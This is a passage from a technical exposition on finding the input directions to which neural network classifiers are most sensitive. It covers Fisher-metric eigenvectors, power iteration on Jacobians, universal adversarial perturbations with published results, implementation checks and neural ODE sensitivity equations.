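This makes the eigenvector practical to compute, even though G itself would have about 23 billion entries for such a classifier. Instead of forming G, Sengupta and Anastasio form a matrix M whose K columns are √pi ∇log pi, so that G = M Mᵀ. The K × K matrix MᵀM has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G. If v is its top unit eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ, then M v/√λ is the top unit eigenvector of G. Most of the computation is one backward pass per class, which is trivial for two classes but considerable for 1,000.

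### The one-step spectral attack

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) turned this eigenvector into an early attack in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Their one-step spectral attack starts from a random unit vector η and repeatedly replaces it with G η, rescaled to unit length, until it converges. The product G η is the sum of pi (gi·η) gi over the classes, where gi is the gradient of the loss for class i, so the attack never has to store G. If adding η fails to raise the loss, the attack uses −η. For a dataset with many classes, the algorithm samples classes according to their predicted probabilities, with about a fifth as many draws as there are classes. On ILSVRC-2012, the 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark, sampling cut the time from 48 seconds to 3.

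They tested the attack on a small network for MNIST handwritten digits, a shortened VGG network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-152 for ILSVRC-2012. One comparison method follows the gradient of the loss, and another moves towards a randomly chosen wrong class. For the loss gradient, they also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each image:

| Dataset | Loss gradient: images fooled | Loss gradient: mean l2 size | Spectral attack: images fooled | Spectral attack: mean l2 size |
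|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.98% | 2.11 | 95.68% | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.21% | 1.11 | 97.85% | 1.06 |
| ILSVRC-2012 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 |

The spectral attack needed 15% less perturbation on MNIST, but only about 2% less on ILSVRC-2012. Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with a margin search towards each plausible rival class, which would have been a harder test. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) later split the same perturbation budget into two steps to account for changes in G along the path. This fooled an MNIST network more often at every budget they tried.

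Zhao and colleagues also found that, across 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. Adversarial images tended to have larger eigenvalues than ordinary ones, so the team trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to detect attacks from the 20 largest eigenvalues. Both datasets have ten classes, so at most nine of those 20 can be nonzero.

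Across five attacks, the detector's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random harmless one) was 93% to 99% on MNIST and 80% to 99% on CIFAR-10. It beat a combination of two earlier detection methods in nine of the ten cases. On MNIST, a detector trained on one attack still had an AUC of at least 89% on the others. But none of the five attacks was designed to keep the eigenvalues small. An attacker who knew about the detector could push the image well past the boundary, to where the network assigns high probability to the wrong class and the eigenvalues are small again.

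*Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019) also reports detecting attacks on MNIST, with an AUC of 92% to 94%. Its Fisher information uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights, so it is a different matrix from G.

### A measure that does not depend on units

The top eigenvalue of G still depends on how we scale the inputs. In the example, changing the units of the second input as before raises this eigenvalue from 1.49 to 16.3.

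Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by using G to measure the size of the perturbation as well. For a quantity of interest f, such as the cross-entropy loss, their influence measure is the largest value of

(∇f·d)² / dᵀG d

over perturbations d that change the probabilities. It equals ∇fᵀG⁺∇f, where the pseudoinverse G⁺ inverts G on the directions with nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the rest. They prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the measure unchanged. The Jacobian norm lacks this property. Their aim was to compare perturbations of quantities with no common scale, such as an image and the weights of different layers.

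However, the invariance removes the steepness of the gradient as well as the units. In the example, the gradient of the loss for class 1 is −0.182 g, and the measure is 0.182/0.818 = 0.223. The vector g cancels, so a network with a gradient a hundred times as steep would get the same value if it predicted the same probabilities. With K classes, if G has its full rank of K − 1, the measure for this loss is (1 − py)/py, where py is the predicted probability of the class. For a perturbation of a whole image, the measure then depends only on the network's confidence.

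Shu and Zhu's experiments are consistent with this interpretation. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with the largest values were mostly hard for people to classify too. Their plots for perturbing all the weights looked much like those for perturbing the images, as expected if both depend only on py. The measure also detected artificial outliers made by overlapping two digits with higher precision than the Jacobian norm. It is therefore useful for finding doubtful inputs, but not for measuring how steeply the output responds. The cancellation no longer holds when the perturbation covers fewer values than G's full rank, as with a single pixel. Shu and Zhu used the measure's values for single pixels to choose targets for one-pixel attacks.

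### Recent uses of the same metric

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses the metric mostly for analysis and training. Sengupta and Anastasio split a medical image into a sensitive part, which is its projection onto the top eigenvectors, and a remainder. They then replaced 1% to 3% of the pixels with noise, choosing either the pixels where the sensitive part was largest or those where the remainder was smallest. Replacing the first set damaged classification far more, and the difference between the two sets was greater than for six established methods of highlighting important pixels. The comparison is not quite even, because each of those six methods used a single map to choose both sets. Two of the three tasks also had only two classes, so the sensitive part was a multiple of the margin gradient.

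*The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) uses the top eigenvector in a classifier's latent space, a compressed representation of the input, and traces it back to see which features change. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) argues that training stretches a network's internal representation where the Fisher information of the categories is highest.

Shen, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, add the trace of G to the training loss. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, instead train classifiers on images moved along the signs of the top eigenvector's entries. With two classes, G has rank one and taking the signs gives the exact l-infinity optimum. With more classes, it is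 a heuristic, because solving the problem exactly again requires searching the corners of a cube.

### When the softmax saturates

A softmax saturates when one probability is so close to 1 that changes in the logits barely affect it. Zhang and colleagues show that the top eigenvalue is then about exp(−m)‖∇m‖², where m is the margin. They treat a small eigenvalue as a sign that the region is stable and robust.

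The example shows why this is unsafe. Multiplying both logits by 10 leaves every input's label unchanged, and the linear forecast still puts the boundary at a distance of 0.474. The squared gradient rises a hundredfold, but the product of the probabilities falls nearly 500,000-fold, so the top eigenvalue drops from 1.49 to 0.0003. The quadratic formula then forecasts a divergence of 0.00003 at the boundary. Even if the logits were exactly linear all the way, the true divergence there would be 0.69, because the prediction would have gone from near certainty to 50:50. G correctly describes the effect of very small perturbations at the starting point, but it does not show how fast the probabilities will change further out.

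Saturation can also change the direction. In the three-class variant, multiplying the logits by 10 turns the top eigenvector from (−0.999, 0.046) to about (−0.953, 0.304). The probability of class 3 shrinks much faster than that of class 2, so the eigenvector now points towards class 2, although class 3 still has the nearer boundary. If the logits are even larger, the computer rounds the smaller probabilities to zero and the direction can't be recovered.

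The top eigenvalue is also an unreliable guide to robustness in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 classifiers, and VGG16 had the smallest mean top eigenvalue, 0.09, compared with 2.18 for DenseNet121. VGG16 was also the hardest to attack, but a 20-step gradient attack still succeeded on 56% of images, compared with 95% for DenseNet121. Their alternative score, the mean of one over the eigenvalue, was about 98,000 for VGG16 and at most 125 for the other three, which suggests that a few saturated images dominate the average. For ResNet18, the mean eigenvalue was higher on chest X-rays (5.95) than on ImageNet (1.11), but an optimiser-based attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet pictures.

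Wei and colleagues also found almost no difference in robustness between two networks whose median top eigenvalues differed about fourfold. On CIFAR-10, their eigenvector-trained ResNet-18 had a median of 0.029, and a second version, trained on perturbations that raise the loss and the divergence together, had a median of 0.113. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the two classified 70.5% and 70.2% of images correctly.

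*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a language model gives the next word a high probability, this does not guarantee that the internal state behind it is stable. It proposes a safe radius for changes to that state, equal to a tolerance divided by the norm of the Jacobian of the probabilities. But this Jacobian contains the same matrix, diag(p) − p pᵀ, so the radius also grows without limit as the softmax saturates.

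With two classes, we can remove the effect of the network's confidence by dividing the eigenvalue by p1p2, which leaves the squared length of the margin gradient. With more classes, we can divide the logits by a constant greater than 1 before computing G. This keeps the smaller probabilities from vanishing, but the direction then depends on the constant. To study whether the label can change, we can use the margin between the predicted class and each plausible rival, because its gradient doesn't shrink merely because the network is confident. G is better when the probabilities themselves matter and the network is not already near certainty.

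## Computing the direction for one input or for many

For a single output, a margin or a loss, we need only the gradient Jᵀu, which takes one backward pass through the network. To maximize the length of the whole output change, we need the leading singular vector of J, which takes more computation. The best method for finding it depends on the number of outputs.

### Forward and reverse differentiation

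Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every step of a program, which gives derivatives that are exact apart from rounding. It can work through a network's layers forward or backward.

Forward differentiation starts with an input change v and computes the Jacobian-vector product J v. In the two-input example at x = (1, 0.5), take v = (−0.03, 0.04). The first weight matrix turns this into changes of 0.01 and −0.07 in the hidden units' inputs. Both units have slope 1, so their outputs change by the same amounts. The output weights then give output changes of 2·0.01 − 0.07 = −0.05 and 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.08, the same changes predicted in the first section.

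Reverse differentiation starts with a vector u, which has one weight for each output, and computes the vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu. For the margin, u = (1, −1). The first hidden unit contributes to the outputs with weights 2 and 1, so the margin's derivative with respect to that unit is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. The second contributes with weights 1 and −1, so the derivative with respect to it is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. We multiply both derivatives by the units' slopes, which are again 1, and pass them back through the first weight matrix. The derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1, which gives the margin gradient (3, −1).

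According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, evaluating the network and either product together takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating the network alone. Each additional product J v at the same input adds about as much work as one evaluation. Forward and reverse differentiation differ more in memory use. Forward differentiation can discard each layer's values after using them, but reverse differentiation must keep them for its backward pass, so its memory use grows with depth.

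Software that offers only reverse differentiation can still compute J v with two backward passes. The first pass computes g(u) = Jᵀu, treating u as a variable. Since g is linear in u, its Jacobian is the constant matrix Jᵀ. The second pass goes backward through g and multiplies v by the transpose of that matrix, which is J. In the example, g(u) = (3u1, u1 + 2u2). Its dot product with v = (−0.03, 0.04) is −0.05u1 + 0.08u2, whose derivatives with respect to u1 and u2 are −0.05 and 0.08, the entries of J v. The value of u doesn't affect the result, so we can set it to zero.

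The blog post *A new trick* (2017) derives this method and describes it as probably already known to specialists. In Theano, a library that simplifies the whole calculation before running it, the method compiled to the same program as forward differentiation. The method was much less efficient in Autograd, which has to run a function before it can differentiate it.

For ReLU networks, we can compute J v more directly. We record which units are on at x, then pass v through the layers with the biases removed, holding those units on and the others off. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) uses the piecewise linear structure of such networks to make these products about twice as fast on average.

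### From one backward pass to the full Jacobian

For a scalar target, one backward pass gives g = Jᵀu, and the dual-norm formula turns g into the best perturbation. No method in this section needs less computation.

If the target is the length of the output change and there are few outputs, we can compute the whole Jacobian. A backward pass with u set to (1, 0, 0, ...) gives the first row, one with (0, 1, 0, ...) gives the second, and so on, so we need one backward pass per output. Forward passes would give one column at a time, so an image would need one pass per pixel value. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) also builds its Jacobians by rows, but with respect to the network's weights.

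The backward passes can run as a batch. In a small test in the JAX documentation, 128 vector-Jacobian products took 70.5 milliseconds when run one after another and 3.46 milliseconds when run as a batch.

A singular value decomposition of the stored matrix then gives all the singular values and vectors. For a classifier with 150,528 inputs, the Jacobian takes only 6 megabytes in single precision with ten classes, and about 600 with 1,000 classes. Hidden layers are much larger. The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs, so its Jacobian at one image would fill about 480 gigabytes. In such cases we can use power iteration, which never stores J.

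| Method | Derivative passes at x | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a scalar target | 1 backward | One vector the size of the input |
| Full Jacobian with K outputs | K backward | K such vectors |
| Power iteration with r rounds | r forward, r backward | A few vectors |

### What the derivatives save

People often recommend this approach because it finds the direction "without repeated forward passes on perturbed data". That is, it runs the network only on the original input x and computes all the derivatives there, so it never evaluates f(x + d) for a trial perturbation d.

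The calculation takes more than one pass. Twenty rounds of power iteration need 20 forward and 20 backward derivative passes, each taking about as much computation as running the network. These passes carry the candidate direction v through the linearised network and never add it to x. Differences between rounds therefore cannot come from the network behaving differently at different inputs, as they could in a trial-and-error search.

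Some methods described as Jacobian-based still run the network on perturbed inputs. *JIVE* (2026), which uses singular vectors to make a generative model's outputs more varied, approximates J v with the finite difference [f(x + εv) − f(x)]/ε. This needs no forward-mode differentiation, but the result depends on ε. It computes products with Jᵀ using ordinary backward passes.

### Power iteration

Power iteration multiplies a starting vector by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The starting vector is a weighted sum of right singular vectors, and each round multiplies the component along vk by σk² before rescaling. Since σ1 is the largest singular value, the component along v1 dominates after enough rounds.

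```
choose a random vector v of length 1
repeat, up to a maximum number of rounds:
    w = J v                        (forward derivative pass at x)
    s = length of w                (current estimate of the gain)
    z = Jᵀ w                       (backward derivative pass at x)
    r = length of (z − s² v) / s²  (how far v is from a singular vector)
    if r is below the tolerance: stop
    v = z / length of z
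return v and s
```

In the two-input example, JᵀJ has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5). Starting from (1, 0), the first round gives (9, 3), which rescales to (0.949, 0.316). The next rounds give:

| Round | Direction | Gain | Angle from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 3.000 | 28.2° |
| 1 | (0.949, 0.316) | 3.225 | 9.7° |
| 2 | (0.906, 0.423) | 3.253 | 3.1° |
| 3 | (0.890, 0.456) | 3.256 | 1.0° |
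| Limit | (0.882, 0.472) | 3.257 | 0° |

The starting vector must have a nonzero component along v1, because multiplication cannot enlarge a component that is zero. A random start practically guarantees this. When the input is an image, almost all of a random vector lies in directions that do not affect the outputs, but the first multiplication by J removes that part.

### The gap between singular values and when to stop

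Convergence is faster when the second singular value is smaller relative to the first. Each round multiplies the ratio of the unwanted component along v2 to the component along v1 by (σ2/σ1)². In the example, this factor is 3.394/10.606 = 0.32, so four rounds reduce the relative error about a hundredfold. If σ2 were 90% of σ1, the same reduction would take 22 rounds, and at 99% it would take about 230.

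If the two values are equal, every unit vector in the plane of v1 and v2 has the same gain, so there is no single most sensitive direction. Roth and colleagues assume that numerical error prevents exact ties. The computation is still slow when the values are nearly equal, and a slight change in the input can then greatly change the direction of the leading vector.

Depth may help here. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) predicts that the singular values of a product of layer matrices spread apart as the number of layers grows. The effect appears only when the product has enough layers, so it isn't guaranteed at an early layer.

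A common stopping rule ends the iteration when the gain stops changing. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), which analyses models that apply the same computation repeatedly, uses up to 10 rounds and a tolerance of 10⁻³. Of its 1,100 test cases, 98.6% met a criterion based on the relative change in the leading singular value.

This rule is better for finding the gain than the direction, because the error in the gain shrinks with the square of the angle. In the example, it stops at round 3, when the gain is correct to 0.01% but the direction is still one degree off. The direction can be much further off when the gap between σ1 and σ2 is small. If σ2 is 99% of σ1 and the current vector lies halfway between v1 and v2, the next round changes the gain by only 0.01%, so the rule stops with the direction still 45 degrees from v1. The gain is then within 0.5% of the maximum, which is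 good enough for causing a large output change, but not for interpreting the pattern in v1 or comparing it with another perturbation.

The quantity r in the pseudocode is a more direct test of the direction, since it is zero only for a singular vector. Near the end, r is about (1 − (σ2/σ1)²) times the angle in radians, so estimating the angle also requires σ2. Repeating the calculation from a second random start and comparing the two directions, ignoring their signs, is another useful check.

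### Several directions at once

Block power iteration finds the first k singular vectors together. It starts with k random vectors, multiplies them all by J and Jᵀ, and makes the results perpendicular to one another before the next round. Otherwise, all k vectors would drift towards v1. A small decomposition within the space they span then separates the individual singular vectors. The method gives σ2 and also speeds up the search for v1, whose error now shrinks by a factor of (σk+1/σ1)² per round instead of (σ2/σ1)². In the near tie above, a block of two would remove the difficulty if σ3 were much smaller. *JIVE* runs only one round because a random direction from the leading subspace is enough for its purpose.

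The Lanczos method gets a better estimate than power iteration from the same products, because it finds the best combination of all the vectors computed so far instead of keeping only the latest one. In the two-input example, it gives the exact direction after two products with JᵀJ, because two vectors already span the plane. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) applies the method to a matrix summed over many data points. Each product takes one forward and one backward pass per data point, and the matrix never has to be stored in memory.

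Randomised methods first reduce J to a smaller matrix. We multiply J by a few random vectors and build a perpendicular basis for the results in the output space. One backward pass for each basis vector then gives a matrix with a few rows, small enough to decompose directly. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) explains that the small matrix keeps the dominant part of the original when the original is close to a low-rank matrix.

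In *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly trained networks amplify small input differences. Where they could, they computed the full Jacobian and decomposed it exactly. For networks with very large inputs and outputs, they used a randomised decomposition, computed five singular values and kept the largest.

### Power iteration for other norms

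Ordinary power iteration measures both the input and the output change by Euclidean length. Boyd's generalised version, which Khrulkov and Oseledets use, allows an lp norm for the input and an lq norm for the output. It rests on the fact that

‖J v‖q = the largest value of u·(J v) over all u whose dual norm is 1.

We can therefore maximise over u and v in turn. With v fixed, the target is linear in u, and with u fixed it is linear in v. The dual-norm formula solves both problems exactly. Combining the two steps gives

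v ← ψp′(Jᵀ ψq(J v)), rescaled to lp norm 1,

where ψr(z) = sign(z)|z|^(r−1), entry by entry, and 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. When p = q = 2, both ψ functions leave their input unchanged and the method becomes ordinary power iteration. For an l-infinity limit, p′ = 1, so the outer function keeps only the signs. Roth and colleagues obtain the same update from projected gradient ascent, which moves v a little way along the gradient of the gain and returns it to the allowed size, by letting the step size go to infinity.

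Neither half of a round can lower the gain, but the process may stop at a direction that is only a local optimum. The two-input example shows this for an l-infinity input limit and an l2 output norm, where each round replaces v with the signs of JᵀJ v. Starting from (1, 0), the product is (9, 3), so the next vector is (1, 1), the global optimum, with a gain of 4.472. But starting from (1, −1), the product is (6, −2), which has the same signs as v, so the iteration stays there with a gain of 2.828.

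*Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant* (2020) gives conditions under which the method always finds the global maximum: the matrix must have no negative entries, its nonzero entries must form a suitable pattern, the norms must be differentiable, and the starting vector must be positive. The Jacobian of an image classifier rarely meets these conditions. *On $r$-to-$p$ norms of random matrices with nonnegative entries* (2020) notes that the method's convergence rate is not generally comparable with that of ordinary power iteration, so the gap between singular values no longer predicts the number of rounds. In practice, one can run the method from several random starts and keep the result with the largest gain.

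### One direction for many inputs

So far, each direction belongs to one input. To find a single perturbation that strongly affects the outputs for many inputs, we can compute the Jacobian at each input and stack the matrices. The stacked matrix maps a perturbation to the list of all the output changes, and its leading singular vector maximises the sum of their squared lengths. At each step of power iteration, we now compute J v at every input, multiply each result by the Jᵀ of the same input, and add up the products.

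For example, at a second input to the small network, x = (0.5, 1), the second hidden unit is off, so the Jacobian has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and its leading direction is (0.707, 0.707). Adding the JᵀJ matrices for the two inputs gives rows (14, 8) and (8, 10), whose leading eigenvector is (0.788, 0.615). This shared direction has a gain of 3.22 at the first input and 3.14 at the second, about 99% of the maximum at each, because the two individual directions are only 17 degrees apart. If they were perpendicular, any shared direction would have a gain below the maximum for at least one input.

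A shared direction chosen to maximize output length might lower the margin at one input and raise it at another. To lower the total margin, we can add the margin gradients and apply the dual-norm formula to the sum. Here the gradients are (3, −1) and (1, 1), which sum to (4, 0), so the best l2 direction is (−1, 0). It lowers the two margins by 3 and 1 per unit of length, compared with 1.75 and 1.40 for the reversed singular vector. But with images from many classes, the gradients may largely cancel.

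### Universal perturbations of image classifiers

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a classifier's predicted label for most of the images we add it to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that their patterns changed up to 93% of predictions. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses the algorithm against systems that recognise individual radio transmitters, and describes its steps. For each example, the algorithm adds the current pattern, searches for the further change that takes the result to the decision boundary, and updates the pattern. It therefore runs the network repeatedly on perturbed data.

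Khrulkov and Oseledets replaced this loop with the singular vector of a stacked Jacobian. They reasoned that a perturbation that strongly disturbs a hidden layer will probably also disturb the prediction. For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so they used the generalised power method and computed J v with two backward passes.

They measured the layer's change in the l10 norm, as a smoother substitute for l-infinity, and scaled each perturbation to change every pixel value by 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The fooling rate is the share of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images whose predicted label changed. For the two VGG networks, the results were:

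| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 0.52 | 785 | 0.60 |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 0.39 | 1,275 | 0.33 |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 0.50 | 1,601 | 0.50 |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 0.50 | 3,064 | 0.52 |

For ResNet50, the first convolution gave the highest fooling rate, 0.44, with a singular value of 60. Three other layers gave 0.34 or 0.35, with singular values from 16 to 139.

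VGG-16 shows the same mismatch between singular value and fooling rate as VGG-19. In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value in the table produced the best perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between singular values and fooling rates across networks, since ResNet50 has much smaller singular values and lower fooling rates. They also say that VGG-19 generally has larger singular values than VGG-16. But in all four layers in the table, VGG-16's values are about one and a half to two times VGG-19's, and VGG-19 is easier to fool. The singular value measures the disturbance to one layer, and later layers may amplify or suppress it.

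The number of images had little effect. With only 16 images, the fooling rate on VGG-19 was 56%, and using different images in each round of the power method made almost no difference. This suggests that a few images are enough to find the directions to which an early layer responds strongly on most images.

In a direct comparison on VGG-19, the fooling rate of Khrulkov and Oseledets's method levelled off at about 63%, using the l5 norm for the layer's change. The earlier algorithm reached roughly 20% with 128 images and took about 10 minutes. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that their method takes about one minute with 32 images and 30 rounds, not counting the time to set up the derivatives. They report that the original study needed around 3,000 images for a fooling rate near 60%.

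The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one used to compute them:

| Computed on | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| ResNet50 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The VGG-19 perturbation fooled both other networks more often than their own perturbations did, so the method had not found the best universal perturbation for either. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all three networks detect edges in their early layers, and that the edge-like patterns in the perturbations disrupt this step. The patterns resemble published images of what early layers respond to, which supports the idea, but Khrulkov and Oseledets did not test it separately.

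### Later work on universal perturbations

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) tested the method on nine other networks, with 256 images and the same limit on pixel changes. Even with the best layer and output norm for each network, the fooling rate ranged from 13% on EfficientNetB3 to 50% on ResNet101. It was 26% on ViT, a transformer. The earlier rate of 60% therefore reflects the vulnerability of VGG-19 as well as the strength of the method.

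Transfer between networks was usually weaker too, with 70 of the 72 rates below 36%. Lower layers again produced better perturbations, but on most of these networks a larger q lowered the fooling rate instead of raising it. An analyst should therefore tune q for each network.

Their own method changes only 5% of the pixels. After each round of power iteration, it keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero, with the number kept falling in stages. This raised the fooling rate to between 15% and 95%. But the method could change those pixels by up to their full range, while the dense perturbations could change each value by only 10/255, so the two sets of rates do not show that sparse perturbations are more effective at equal size.

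Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed adding the size of the early layers' Jacobians to the training loss as a defence, but did not test it. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives upper limits on the effect of universal perturbations from the norms of Jacobians computed on data. In its experiments, penalising the Jacobian made networks up to four times as robust to these perturbations without reducing ordinary accuracy. However, a first-order calculation leaves out curvature, and *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) notes that small universal perturbations are more likely to succeed when the decision boundary is positively curved.

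More recent attacks mostly optimise the perturbation directly. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary search, and describes how universal perturbations have spread to text classification and image retrieval. According to *LymphNode* (2026), the strongest recent methods typically need a lot of training data. *LymphNode* uses a universal perturbation to lock a model against unauthorised use, and chooses a method that needs no data. A singular vector computed from a few dozen images needs some data, but much less than the strongest methods, and is a reasonable first test of whether a network has a weakness shared across inputs.

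### Faults that produce the wrong direction

A faulty implementation can still return a plausible unit vector. For example, power iteration may converge to the singular vector of the wrong matrix. Four faults are common.

The network must be in evaluation mode when the direction is computed. Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. If it stays on, the forward and backward passes may use different units, in which case J and Jᵀ come from different networks. Batch normalisation in training mode rescales each input using the other inputs in the batch, so the derivative depends on them too. Both problems can be detected by running the same input twice and in different batches, and checking whether the output changes.

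Many image classifiers preprocess their input by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a constant. Differentiating with respect to the preprocessed values rescales every derivative, and if the constant differs between colour channels, it also gives the wrong direction. The derivative should be taken with respect to the same input that the size limit applies to.

Sixteen-bit floating-point numbers have only about two to four significant decimal digits, depending on the format. Small derivatives can round to zero, and rounding errors in each iteration may hide slow convergence. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* converts the relevant operations to 32 bits before differentiating.

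**Steps that block or lack a derivative.** Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, even though larger input changes can alter its output. Some programs also contain commands that stop derivatives, often to save memory during training. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* removes these commands and confirms that the model's internal state stays exactly the same.

Two tests find most of these faults. The first compares u·(J v) with v·(Jᵀu) for random vectors u and v. The two values must be equal. In the two-input example, both are 3 when u = (1, −1) and v = (1, 0). This test shows whether the two products use the same matrix, but not whether it is the right one, so it misses preprocessing that was left out of both.

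The second test compares J v with the central difference

[f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h,

where f must include every step from the original input to the output. This does require running perturbed inputs, but only two per check, and the search itself still needs none.

The central difference can be inaccurate if the step size h is too large or too small. For the margin-lowering direction v = (−0.949, 0.316), J v = (−2.53, 0.63). With h = 0.1, the central difference matches this exactly. With h = 0.5, it gives (−2.40, 0.50), because the second hidden unit switches off at one of the two evaluation points. With h = 10⁻⁶ in single precision and outputs near 3.5, rounding alone can shift the result by 0.1.

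We should therefore try several values of h, such as 10⁻¹, 10⁻² and 10⁻³ times the scale of the input. A correct derivative agrees with the finite difference over a range of h. If the two differ by a constant factor, preprocessing is the likely cause. If J v is zero where the finite difference is not, something is blocking the derivative. When the input is rounded, h must be larger than the rounding step, or both may be zero and appear to agree.

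For smooth networks, the complex-step method avoids the rounding error caused by a tiny h. It evaluates f(x + ihv), where i is the square root of −1, and divides the imaginary part by h. As *Forward and Reverse Automatic Differentiation In A Nutshell* shows, this gives the derivative without subtracting two nearly equal numbers. But every operation must extend smoothly to complex numbers, and the ReLU does not, so the central difference remains the more practical check for most image classifiers.

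## The sensitivity equation for continuous-depth networks

Some networks have no separate layers for the chain rule to multiply together. In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), depth is a continuous variable t, and the state of the network changes with depth according to

x′(t) = s(W(t)x(t) + b(t)), for t from 0 to T.

Here s is the activation function, applied to each entry separately, and W(t) and b(t) are the weights and biases at depth t. The starting state x(0) is the input and the final state x(T) is the output. A small perturbation of the input satisfies its own differential equation, whose solution gives the Jacobian. Jaroudi, Malý and colleagues (2022), in *Standalone Neural ODEs with Sensitivity Analysis*, used this equation to predict how noise spreads through a trained network and to build adversarial examples. They argue that it measures sensitivity without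 running perturbed data through the network and takes less computation than differentiating the network directly.

### Residual layers as Euler steps

A residual network adds a change to its state at each layer instead of replacing the state. With a step size h, layer n computes

x(n+1) = x(n) + h · s(W(n)x(n) + b(n)).

This is also Euler's method for approximating the solution of the differential equation, in which one measures the rate of change, follows it for a short distance h, and repeats. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced neural ODEs as the limit of more layers and smaller steps. On MNIST, their network had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

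In that network, the differential equation replaced only the middle layers. Jaroudi and colleagues use one equation for the whole network, from pixels to class scores. The state at every depth therefore has as many entries as the image, and ten entries of the final state serve as the scores. They set T = 3 and take 150 Euler steps of 0.02, so each of their networks is also an ordinary residual network with 150 layers.

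A residual network doesn't always approach a neural ODE as it gets deeper. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) derives a tight bound on the distance between the two that does not shrink to zero with depth unless the layers vary smoothly from one to the next. For a network with abrupt changes between layers, we should therefore analyse the Euler steps rather than the continuous equation.

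### How a perturbation changes with depth

Suppose we change the input from x(0) to x(0) + εk(0), and the state at depth t changes from x(t) to x(t) + εk(t). The perturbed state obeys the same differential equation as the original:

x′(t) + εk′(t) = s(W(t)x(t) + b(t) + εW(t)k(t)).

We subtract the original equation, divide by ε and let ε shrink to zero. This leaves the neural sensitivity equation,

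k′(t) = s′(W(t)x(t) + b(t)) ⊙ (W(t)k(t)),

where s′ is the slope of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Jaroudi and colleagues also derive a longer version, with extra terms for changes in the weights and biases, and use it to choose the step length during training.

The slopes depend on the original path x(t) but not on k(t), so the equation is linear in k. Doubling k(0) doubles k(T), and there is a matrix P for which k(T) = P k(0). If k(0) is 1 in entry n and 0 elsewhere, k(T) is column n of P. To get every column at once, we replace the vector k with a matrix K that starts as the identity:

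K′(t) = D(t)W(t)K(t), K(0) = I, K(T) = P,

where D(t) is the diagonal matrix of slopes. P is the Jacobian of the whole network.

The sensitivity equation is called the variational equation in the study of dynamical systems. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) show in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* that Euler's method turns it into a product with one factor for each layer. For the networks here, the factor is I + hD(n)W(n). The product is the same as the chain-rule product from the first section, except that each factor has an identity matrix added because each layer keeps its previous state. The product is exact for the residual network, whether or not the layers vary smoothly.

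A network with a single ReLU unit, a weight of 1 and no bias shows the difference between the two versions. For a positive input, the state obeys x′ = x and the perturbation obeys k′ = k, so over a depth of 3 the perturbation grows by a factor of e³, or 20.1. With 150 Euler steps, the factor is 1.02¹⁵⁰, or 19.5, which is the exact derivative of the 150-layer network.

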